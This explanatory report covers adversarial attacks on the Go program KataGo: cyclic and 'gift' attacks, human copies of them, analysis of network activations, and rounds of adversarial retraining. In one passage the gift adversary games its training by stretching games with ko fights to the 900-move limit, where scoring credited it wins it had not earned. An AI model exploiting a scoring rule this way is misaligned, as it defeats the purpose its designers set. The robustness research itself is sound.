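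The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, and with unlimited search KataGo would play perfectly even if its network misjudged every ring. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits to 82 percent at a million, a drop too large to put down to chance. The further drop to 72 percent at ten million could be chance, because each of these last two tests had 50 games, which gives 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 69 to 91 percent and 58 to 84 percent. Those tests also ran the search on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, respectively, to save time. More threads tend to weaken a search with the same number of visits, so a single-threaded KataGo might have defended somewhat better.

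The adversary's win rate could fall for reasons other than KataGo judging rings better. Variant S predicts KataGo less accurately when KataGo searches a lot, and at a million visits KataGo searches far more than any victim the adversary trained against. Deeper search might also lead KataGo to build fewer rings. To separate these explanations, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an older version of the adversary, each at the last point where KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in those positions.

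| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the lost games) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Here the ring already exists and no adversary has to predict anything, so the improvement must come from better play in the position. The sample is small, but it supports the claim that search makes KataGo more robust.

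However, the older adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final one set traps that were harder to see. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by the older adversary against 1,600 visits. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. This shows that KataGo can misplay some positions even with a hundred times more search than programs typically use in computer tournaments. It doesn't show how common such positions are, since all five came from lost games.

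At ten million visits, KataGo is also slow, taking more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The shortest of the eight published games at this setting lasted 306 moves, so KataGo's moves alone would take more than six days on such a machine. The adversary would still win most games. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used about one hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

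The measured win rates may understate the weakness. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, but in five of them it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. The researchers replayed these five positions with variant R, which simulates the victim's search. With 100 simulated visits, the adversary found the right move in three of them, and with 100,000 it found it in all five. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 network evaluations per move, far fewer than KataGo's million. Winning all five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82 to 92 percent. More search therefore helps the victim but requires much more computation, and an attacker can offset part of the benefit.

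### Why a strong program loses to a weak player

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's site. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

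In these games, the adversary modeled its opponents as KataGo without search, which put it at a disadvantage. The researchers doubt that an accurate model would have helped much, because the adversary also does badly against some KataGo checkpoints. The public games at least show that the adversary plays Go poorly when it has no particular weakness to exploit.

These games complete a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No single rating can describe these results. KataGo at 4,096 visits is rated about 5,124, and the adversary wins 97.3 percent of games against it. That win rate would put the adversary at about 5,750, nearly 1,900 points above the highest human rating in history, even though it loses to novices.

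In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) had given reasons to expect few such cycles among strong players. They picture the strategies in a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The shape is widest at fairly low skill and narrows towards the best play. They hypothesise that this shape is typical of games people enjoy, because players can improve with practice but also have many styles available, and style matters less as skill increases.

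"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves part of this by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the construction, each player encodes its strategy in the placement of stones on one half of the board. Both players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. These strategies are useless for playing Go well, so the cycle belongs in the wide part of the top. The proof doesn't show whether the top gets narrower higher up.

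Czarnecki and colleagues base this on experiments with nine games. They generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and sorted them into clusters. The highest cluster contains every player that an unexploitable mixture of all the players would use. They removed this cluster and repeated the procedure with the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles, and the largest ones appeared at medium strength. For Go, however, they used a 3 by 3 board and no players trained by self-play.

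Later, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, played online. But these data include only the players who happened to take part, and none of them had trained for a million games to beat one opponent who never changed. A cycle that depends on such a player would not appear in the data.

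If the sorting procedure were applied to only the adversary, KataGo at 4,096 visits and an amateur, it would put all three in the same cluster, because the unexploitable mixture would use each about a third of the time. If the group also included a player that beat all three, that player would form the highest cluster alone. The hypothesis could therefore still hold for players close to perfect play. KataGo is not close to perfect play, since the adversary's win rate shows that KataGo is highly exploitable.

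The result does refute the inference that a program with a very high rating must be in the narrow part of the top. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that training can produce highly exploitable players and that cycles may affect learning algorithms more than people. They cited weaknesses that human players had found in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Wang and colleagues provide a much clearer case in Go, at a level of play where people had good reason to expect mostly transitive results.

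### What KataGo misjudges

In games against the cyclic adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. Sometimes it swings back and forth before collapsing. In one randomly chosen game, it changed abruptly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over a ko. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

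Wang and colleagues measured these errors with the binary cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. If a player predicts a win with 99 percent probability and then loses the game, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. A 50 percent prediction gives a loss of only 0.69 whatever the result. In the games that KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, its average loss was far above the level for ordinary self-play during most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

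This curve and the win rates together show that KataGo is overconfident. The curve alone would not prove it, because it includes only games KataGo lost, and even a perfectly calibrated player will have made bad predictions in the games it lost. But a player that is right to be 99 percent confident should lose one such game in a hundred, and KataGo loses more than nine in ten.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that the attack works because the network passes information along a group from stone to stone and, on a ring, cannot detect when the information has returned to a stone it has already reached. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and treat the ring as very safe. For example, a ring with five liberties loses a straightforward race against attackers with seven, but if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets ten and predicts that the ring will win.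 *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how the Go program Leela Zero works internally, also describes the attack as confusing a network about a ring's liberties, and proposes it for future research.

A wrong count of the liberties now on the board seems unlikely to fully explain why the cyclic attack works, because KataGo's network receives liberty counts as part of its input. Ordinary program code computes these counts, which KataGo includes because Go networks sometimes miss simple captures. The network must also judge how many liberties a group can gain or lose during a fight, and the error could lie there.

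To find where in the network the misjudgement appears, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by as little as one stone. In one position the ring was complete, and in the other it was broken or had a gap. They chose the changes so that the safety of every group and the best next move stayed the same and the score shifted by at most one point. Several KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two positions very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring itself matters.

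They then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each of the about 40 layers they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activations within a pair were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out less when the ring was safe, and showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the changed stone didn't affect it. They also stood out when the researchers compared the 2022 network with a later checkpoint that had trained on some cyclic positions.

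These results link the channels to rings but do not show that the channels cause the mistake. A network that judged rings correctly might also have channels that respond to them, and the error could arise later, when the network uses that information. It could also arise earlier. The 2022 network and the later checkpoint began to diverge noticeably around layer 16, and especially at layers 21 and 22, so layer 26 may only pass the error on. Wang and colleagues also say that these channels may not be the root of the problem.

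The researchers compared only four pairs of positions and did not report a causal test, which would change the activations of these channels and check whether KataGo then judged the ring correctly. Their comparison cannot confirm Wu's hypothesis, because a difference in activations does not show what the network is calculating. It does narrow down where to look for an explanation of the error, and perhaps where to try to correct it.

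## People and other programs: how far the cyclic attack carries

The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, so it might have been exploiting a weakness found only in that program. To check, Wang and colleagues played it, without further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program. ELF searched 80,000 positions per move, as it had against professionals, and Leela Zero searched up to 40,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo's 2022 network at 128 visits, which the researchers estimate is already stronger than any human.

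The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5 percent). It was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, and those predictions were often wrong.

### What a 3.5 percent win rate means

These rates look like a failure next to the 97.3 percent against KataGo. A reader made this point in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post from February 2023, and suggested that the attack revealed a problem with one program and not with Go programs in general. Tony Wang replied with an argument from ratings. Suppose ELF were only as strong as the world's best human player, then rated 3,828. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5 percent of games against such an opponent is weaker by

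$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035} \approx 576 \text{ points},$$

which gives a rating of about 3,250, good enough for the world's top 250. ELF is probably much stronger than that. With the estimate of 4,395 for its final version, the adversary's rating would be about 3,820, almost level with the best human.

Five wins are a small sample, so the true win rate could plausibly lie between about 1 and 8 percent. On the cautious assumption about ELF's strength, that corresponds to ratings between roughly 3,050 and 3,400. Even the bottom of that range is a professional's rating, but the adversary loses to novices, and a player that weak should essentially never beat ELF. Wang added that the adversary had won its games against both programs by capturing rings, and the reader withdrew the objection.

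The argument depends on the cycle between adversary, program and amateur. A win rate $w$ below one half does not by itself show that a program is exploitable, because the lower bound on exploitability, $2w-1$, is then negative. It is also little evidence of how an adversary trained against ELF or Leela Zero would do. David Wu suspects that the programs' results differ mostly because no adversary was trained against those two, although differences in playing style may also make rings easier to set up against some programs than others.

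Wu also checked the move probabilities and win estimates that the networks of Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another independent AlphaZero-style program) gave for positions with cyclic groups. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. This is more direct evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's few wins, because it doesn't depend on whether an opponent trained on KataGo can steer a different program into such a position.

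Wu thinks these programs share the weakness because they all use convolutional networks and see very few large rings in training. He estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt arises naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A network that handles all other groups correctly would therefore gain little from learning a more complicated method that also works for rings. Wu was over 70 percent confident in the general idea.

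### Pelrine's games

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack himself, without a computer's help during play. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up and the strongest bot then available on the server. With so few games, his true win rate could be as low as 68 percent, but even that would be extraordinary for a human.

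Pelrine's rank of 6 dan is roughly equivalent to international master in chess, according to the blog post. He is not a professional, and by the Elo estimates even a weak professional would win only about one game in 25,000 against KataGo's 2022 network at 512 visits. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

His games follow the same plan as the adversary's, but he also makes sure to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Against Leela Zero, he had the small inner group in place by move 61. At move 95, he passed up a safe connection to try to enclose the ring, and he succeeded by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not detect the danger in time and resigned at move 199.

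Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 in games where he gave it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board before the first move. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the group harder to build. By move 141 he had closed the outer encirclement, but it had many defects, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group.

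These games show that the attack can work without gray-box access to the program under attack. Pelrine had no access to the network output of JBXKata005 or Leela Zero, and he did not need many practice games against either. Someone could therefore learn an attack from an open-source program and use it against a program whose network is secret.

### Reproductions by other players

By the time of the conference paper, players outside the team had already used the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, the open-source program Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Wang and colleagues list these results without win rates or search settings, so the results show that the attack works on several programs but not how reliably.

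The evidence on Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, is weaker. In the discussion of the blog post, Tony Wang pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy all misjudge prepared positions with cyclic groups. The video doesn't show a complete game against Golaxy, and to use the attack in one, a player has to reach such a position from an empty board while the program chooses its own moves. FineArt did later lose to human players who used the attack. The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones, as Pelrine did.

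### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

Wang and colleagues kept "superhuman" in their paper's title, while the blogger used the post's title to deny that any Go program is superhuman. The blogger had been certain that strong programs understood liberties and living groups, which are among the first things a beginner learns. A human can now beat the best programs almost every time without using a computer during the game, and for the blogger the match score is what counts. If Pelrine learned the plan from an adversary's games, that is ordinary preparation. Chess players also study their opponents with computers and use the refutations they find, and they still get credit for their wins.

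A critic in the comments answered that Pelrine's plan was found by a search that used a substantial fraction of the compute needed to train KataGo. The critic argued that if someone queried a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a trap, then beat him with it, it would be unclear who had beaten whom. Another commenter thought that if Carlsen kept playing an opening after someone found a refutation, he would probably have an answer ready. A released Go network can't prepare an answer until its developers retrain it.

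The history is another reason to keep the word. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before their adversary found it, so human skill alone had not been enough. The blog post has a good reply, which is that Pelrine could not memorise a tree of winning moves. He learned a general idea and adapted it to new positions against several programs, as a student does with any lesson. And nobody expects Carlsen to have a flaw that a generally weak player could exploit repeatedly.

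The compute objection is about who deserves credit for discovering the attack. It matters less for predicting the next game, because once the plan is public, a strong amateur can use it without repeating the search. The two sides also have different opponents in mind. KataGo is superhuman in the average-case sense, since it beats even the best professionals at ordinary Go, but it is not superhuman against everyone who knows the attack, nor is it human-robust as Tseng and colleagues later defined it. Anyone who calls a program superhuman therefore needs to specify the opponents, and especially whether they may look for its weaknesses first.

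### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 by very different means, in a Seoul match marking ten years since Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning before the first move.

| Game | Date | Winner | Result | Moves | Shin's final lead, down from 18.5 points |
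|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Resignation | 245 | None |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 | 11.5 |

According to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. It also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily put its capacity at 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If "variations" means visits, that is about fifty times the 512 visits at which the 2022 network is rated 4,500.

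Few people expected Shin to win the match. KataGo had dominated professionals when it gave them two stones and had often won when it gave three or four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones.

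In the first game, his lead began to slip after move 70 and was gone by move 102, as IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) recounts. In the second, he steered into a long standard opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves and left less room for complications. His lead had fallen to about 6 points when he cut through KataGo's stones in the centre, which widened it to 8. KataGo's counterattack then lowered his estimated chance of winning to 89 percent before he found the right continuation. In the third game, he avoided large fights and built territory, and his chance of winning stayed above 95 percent.

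The match reports describe careful preparation and defensive play. None of them mentions a ring of stones or says that Shin used a known blind spot. The closest link to a known weakness is the opening of the second game, which 羊城晚报 identifies as the "Flying Dagger", a sequence named after the professional Mi Yuting. In 2023, Tony Wang listed this sequence among the known weaknesses of Go programs, but said developers had since countered it well enough that nobody could use it to beat KataGo consistently. The match reports describe it as a way to shrink the contested part of the board and do not claim that KataGo made a mistake in it.

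Shin did think that KataGo had a weakness, which was that it plays too perfectly and does not take desperate risks when it is behind. That may help an opponent who starts with a lead, but it is a matter of style and does not make KataGo lose games it has already won. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that he still could not confidently claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and that his win did not compare with Lee's single victory over AlphaGo in an even game. Before the match, he had said that an even game against such a program was currently impossible to win. Afterwards, he told Kyunghyang Shinmun (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*) that defence would hardly be enough without a head start and that he would have to go back to his usual fighting style.

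### Two stones received and nine stones given

The number of handicap stones needed to make games between two players even measures the gap in their general skill. Shin's result suggests a gap of around two stones under the match conditions, but only loosely, because two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. The scores show that KataGo was still the better player. It gained 14 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third, but lost both because he had started 18.5 points ahead.

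Pelrine gave the bot nine stones, which would be worth more than 80 points at the value per stone in Shin's match. He could not hope to make that up through better ordinary play, so he needed the bot to lose a whole group that it could have saved. His win does not measure his skill at Go. If it did, he would be nine stones stronger than a KataGo bot, and because KataGo is roughly two stones stronger than Shin, an amateur would be about eleven stones stronger than the world's best player. The KataGo versions that Pelrine and Shin played were years apart and ran on different hardware, but those differences cannot account for such an absurd result.

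The two players also had to treat KataGo's judgement in opposite ways. As 羊城晚报 observes, when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer, and this pushes strong players to avoid fights. Shin mostly respected that judgement and protected his lead, but Pelrine knew it was wrong about one kind of group and kept attacking while the program played elsewhere. If KataGo judged rings better, Pelrine would lose his advantage and Shin's chances would stay much the same. A general gain in strength could be enough to beat Shin and still leave the program's rings open to capture.

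## Repair by training on hand-made positions

In mid-December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He first used hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Players on the internet then found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them. Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training.

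The rest of the training stays the same. Two copies of the network play on from the given position, and the result trains the value head. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe and the other side then captures it, training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The adversary does not take part, which saves computation because a seeded game begins close to the critical moment, while a game against the adversary can take well over a hundred moves to get there. But someone who understands Go has to create the positions, and the positions can only cover kinds of rings that somebody has already thought of.

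Wu had used custom starting positions before. About 14 percent of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that would otherwise rarely arise, partly to improve the program's analysis of human games. He also used such positions to correct KataGo's mistakes in the Flying Dagger opening.

Wang and colleagues explain that Wu kept the share of cyclic positions small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. Most people use KataGo for ordinary Go, and a game that starts from a contrived ring teaches the network little about that. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 10 games in 10,000, so even 8 seeded games in 10,000 increased their number by at least 80 percent, and by much more if the natural rate is far below that limit.

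### The May 2023 network

The network that KataGo released on 17 May 2023 had trained with these positions for five months. The original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against this network at 32 visits. Even without search, the network won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website.

In this fixed attack, the adversary had finished training before the defence existed. An adaptive attack, in which the adversary trains against the defended program, is a harder test. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the original adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as many as its first training took. It then won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5 percent) at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true win rate at 100,000 visits could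 be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The repair made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the retrained adversary won less than half as often as the original had against the 2022 network. Retraining the adversary also took more computation per percentage point of win rate than the first attack had. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. In 2023, Wu claimed on Reddit only that KataGo should now be "partially resistant" to cyclic groups.

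### The December 2023 network

By December 2023, KataGo had been training with cyclic positions for a year. Its strongest network had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, judged by the amount of training data since those positions were added. It also had a new architecture, with 18 blocks instead of 60, which plays better for the same computation per move.

Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained. Its first victim was a KataGo network from August 2023, playing without search. They then gave the victim more search and switched to newer KataGo networks as they came out, the last dating from 11 December. They named the result the continuous adversary because they kept updating the victim.

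Tseng and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that, after 1,098 more GPU-days of training, the continuous adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It won 65 percent at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The network plays above human level at all three settings.

The continuous adversary almost always builds the same shape inside the ring, while the original adversary varied it more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded training had blocked other versions of the attack, so the adversary had to repeat one that still worked. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's site, describes a typical win against KataGo playing with 65,536 visits. The adversary stakes out a group in the centre, and KataGo has loosely surrounded it by move 98. The adversary completes its inner shape at move 122 and then starts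 to surround KataGo's ring from outside. At move 210, KataGo could still save the ring by connecting it to other stones, but it plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the ring seven moves later.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Even when he built the right shape, KataGo kept defending in time. He succeeded when he hid the last threat behind another one. At move 277, he threatened to cut off some stones trailing from the ring, a natural and valuable move that also took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the trailing stones. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside it, but it played elsewhere and lost. KataGo made the same mistake when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits in the critical position.

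### The gift attack

An adversary trained further from the original one is likely to keep building rings. To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, which had taken only 164 GPU-days to train and did not yet use rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, starting at 4 visits and ending at 512. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing, in a place where a repetition rule stops KataGo from taking one back.

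A small invented position in the corner shows how this works. Black, the adversary, has stones on A2 and B2, which are part of a surrounded group that has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live. White, the victim, has safe stones on C2 and D1 and a single stone on B1. A1 and C1 are empty. Black cannot make an eye here, because if Black plays A1, White connects at C1. Black's group is therefore dead even if White leaves the corner alone.

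1. White plays A1 for no good reason. The two white stones on A1 and B1 now have only one liberty, at C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones. Black's new stone also has only one liberty, at B1.
3. White would like to play B1 and capture the stone on C1. That would leave a white stone on B1, with A1 and C1 empty, which is exactly the arrangement before White's first move. Positional superko forbids it.
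4. White has to play somewhere else. Black plays B1, which makes A1 an eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". Even if the recapture had been legal, White would have gained nothing from it, because the board would have looked the same as before the sequence, with Black to move, just as if White had passed.

White can sometimes escape by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. The threat and the answer each add a stone to the board, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. An attacker therefore needs to leave the victim with few such threats.

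In the annotated game on the project's site, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. The adversary later plays stones in KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, that should eventually die. At move 206, KataGo first offers two stones for capture at the top. This does no harm yet, and KataGo repeats it several times there and on the left. At move 263, the adversary makes an eye at the top, so capturing two stones there would now save its whole group. KataGo offers them at move 344. The adversary captures them, superko prevents KataGo from recapturing, and the group has two eyes by move 347. KataGo still appears to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

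The gift adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Its training, including the early checkpoint, took about 1,860 GPU-days, or 6 percent of the victim's. The adversary used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim, but it still won at least 55 percent of games with 64 visits and at least 13 percent with no search.

The adversary also found an unwanted way to win during training. It used long ko fights to drag games out to the 900-move limit, where the training program scored the board as it stood, even if the adversary would have lost had play continued. When the researchers counted such games as losses for the adversary, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. It fell to zero when they made the penalty larger than for any normal loss.

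### Why the gift attack fails against deeper search

The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply when the victim uses more than 1,024 visits. The consequences of the gift appear within two or three moves, so KataGo can find them with a fairly short search once it looks at the right continuation. In the cyclic attack, the adversary can induce the decisive mistake many moves before the capture.

Pelrine could make the gift attack work only when KataGo played without search. He set up three places for a gift, and KataGo revived his groups in two of them. He had no trouble preparing the shapes in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, but these failed because KataGo did not offer the stones.

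He suspects that the attack places conflicting demands on the position. If KataGo finds valuable moves elsewhere, it will play those instead of the gift. If nothing valuable is left elsewhere, its search predicts a local reply from the adversary, follows that reply and finds the disaster. The adversary therefore has to balance the values of moves across the whole board, and must do so more exactly the more KataGo searches. A trained adversary that can query KataGo's network can manage this up to about a thousand visits, but a person apparently cannot.

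### Wu's explanation of the gift

Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule, even though the network receives the current rules as an input. In the corner example, the rule decides the result. Under situational superko, White could recapture, because it was White's turn when the arrangement first appeared and it would now be Black's turn.

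Wu's best guess is that the network generalises too far from positions where the rule makes no difference. The choice of superko rule rarely affects the right move. Shapes like the one in the gift attack are fairly common in real games, but players have often placed the stones in a different order, which makes the recapture legal.

The corner example shows this too. Suppose White's first stone is on A1 instead of B1, and White then plays B1. Black captures both stones by playing C1, as before. White can now recapture at B1, because a single stone on B1 doesn't repeat the earlier position, which had one on A1. The two boards are identical after White's second stone, but Black gets an eye in only one case. A network that had learned to treat the shape as harmless would be right most of the time.

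KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has captured the two stones. When KataGo is deciding whether to offer them, the input does not yet mark the recapture, so either the network has to predict the problem from the earlier positions or the search has to find it.

The network observably ignores the rule, but the explanation of how this arose is still a guess. Nobody has reported a training experiment that varies how often harmless versions of the shape appear. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the weakness is not a side effect of training on rings. The gift adversary nevertheless won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. It had probably learned to steer one particular network into these positions by a path that a different network would not follow.

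### New positions and the May 2024 network

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to the training data. By May 2024, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to no wins in 200 games. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after December 2022, when the decline took several hundred million training steps.

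Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network, again starting from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023. During training, they raised the victim's search from 16 to 1,024 visits. After only 293 more GPU-days, the new adversary won 75 percent of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. They called it the big adversary because it makes KataGo build larger, more elongated rings. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training, but games against victims with more search had come to require a lot of compute.

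With the larger rings, the danger can stay hidden for a long time. In one game against KataGo at 65,536 visits, the adversary first connects some of its surrounding stones, which gives them more liberties. KataGo loses the game by completing the ring at move 198, but the adversary doesn't capture the ring until move 233.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
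| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% (50 games) |
| May 2023 | Retrained in 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained in 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% (200 games) |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
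| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

In the introduction to the published paper, Tseng and colleagues write that retraining raised the original adversary's win rate against the defended program from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence. The 92 percent figure is not in this table, and the introduction does not name the network or the number of visits. The share of computation points to the May 2024 network, because the big adversary and its predecessors took 3,671 GPU-days, or 8.8 percent of that network's 41,511, while the continuous adversary took 13 percent of its victim's. Since the big adversary won 75 percent at 4,096 visits, the 92 percent must come from a setting with less search, probably a few hundred visits. In the first version of the paper, the same sentence had 91 percent, which matches the continuous adversary's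 result at 512 visits. The 92 percent therefore describes a much easier setting for the attacker than the 56 percent at 65,536 visits.

Pelrine also found the big adversary's attack much easier to copy. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups many liberties, so KataGo could not easily break out by capturing one of them. KataGo made the losing mistake at move 232, and he completed the capture at move 253.

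### How much the repair achieved

The seeded training gave partial protection. The big adversary won 56 percent of games against the repaired network at 65,536 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 82 percent against the unprotected 2022 network at about 15 times as many visits. But the repaired networks are still not human-robust, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, and could defeat the gift attack by not offering the stones. The repaired networks also need more extra visits to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat copies of themselves fixed at 512 visits.

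There is little evidence so far that more of this training would make attacks take too much computation to be practical. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, yet retraining an adversary against it took about a quarter of the computation and produced a higher win rate at 4,096 visits. This does not prove that KataGo had become easier to exploit, because other conditions had also changed. The adversary used against the May 2024 network started from one that had already adapted to seeded training, and Tseng and colleagues had improved the training settings so that the victim behaved more as it would in the test games. The two networks also had different architectures.

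Tseng and colleagues report the computation used for an attack as a percentage of all the computation used to train the victim, most of which had nothing to do with defence. KataGo's training between the last network before the repair and the May 2024 network took about 18,400 GPU-days. If 3 games in 1,000 started from cyclic positions and took as much computation as the others, they used about 55 of those GPU-days. The four rounds of adversary training against the repaired networks took more than 4,200. By this measure the defence used far less computation than the attacks, but it depended on them for many of its positions. Wu could add the gift positions only after someone had used about 1,700 GPU-days to find the weakness.

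The fall of the gift attack's win rate to zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tseng and colleagues tested the old gift adversary on the May 2024 network but did not train a new one against it, so the result shows only that the network resists a fixed attack. The May 2023 network had passed the same kind of test before an adaptive attack beat it. There is some reason to expect this repair to hold better, since the gift depends on a short sequence that search can check, while fights around rings take many more forms.

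Commenting on the 2024 results, Wu wrote that KataGo still had many flaws in positions with rings, including some that people consider simple. He expected any one adversary to find and exploit one or two of these flaws without discovering the rest.

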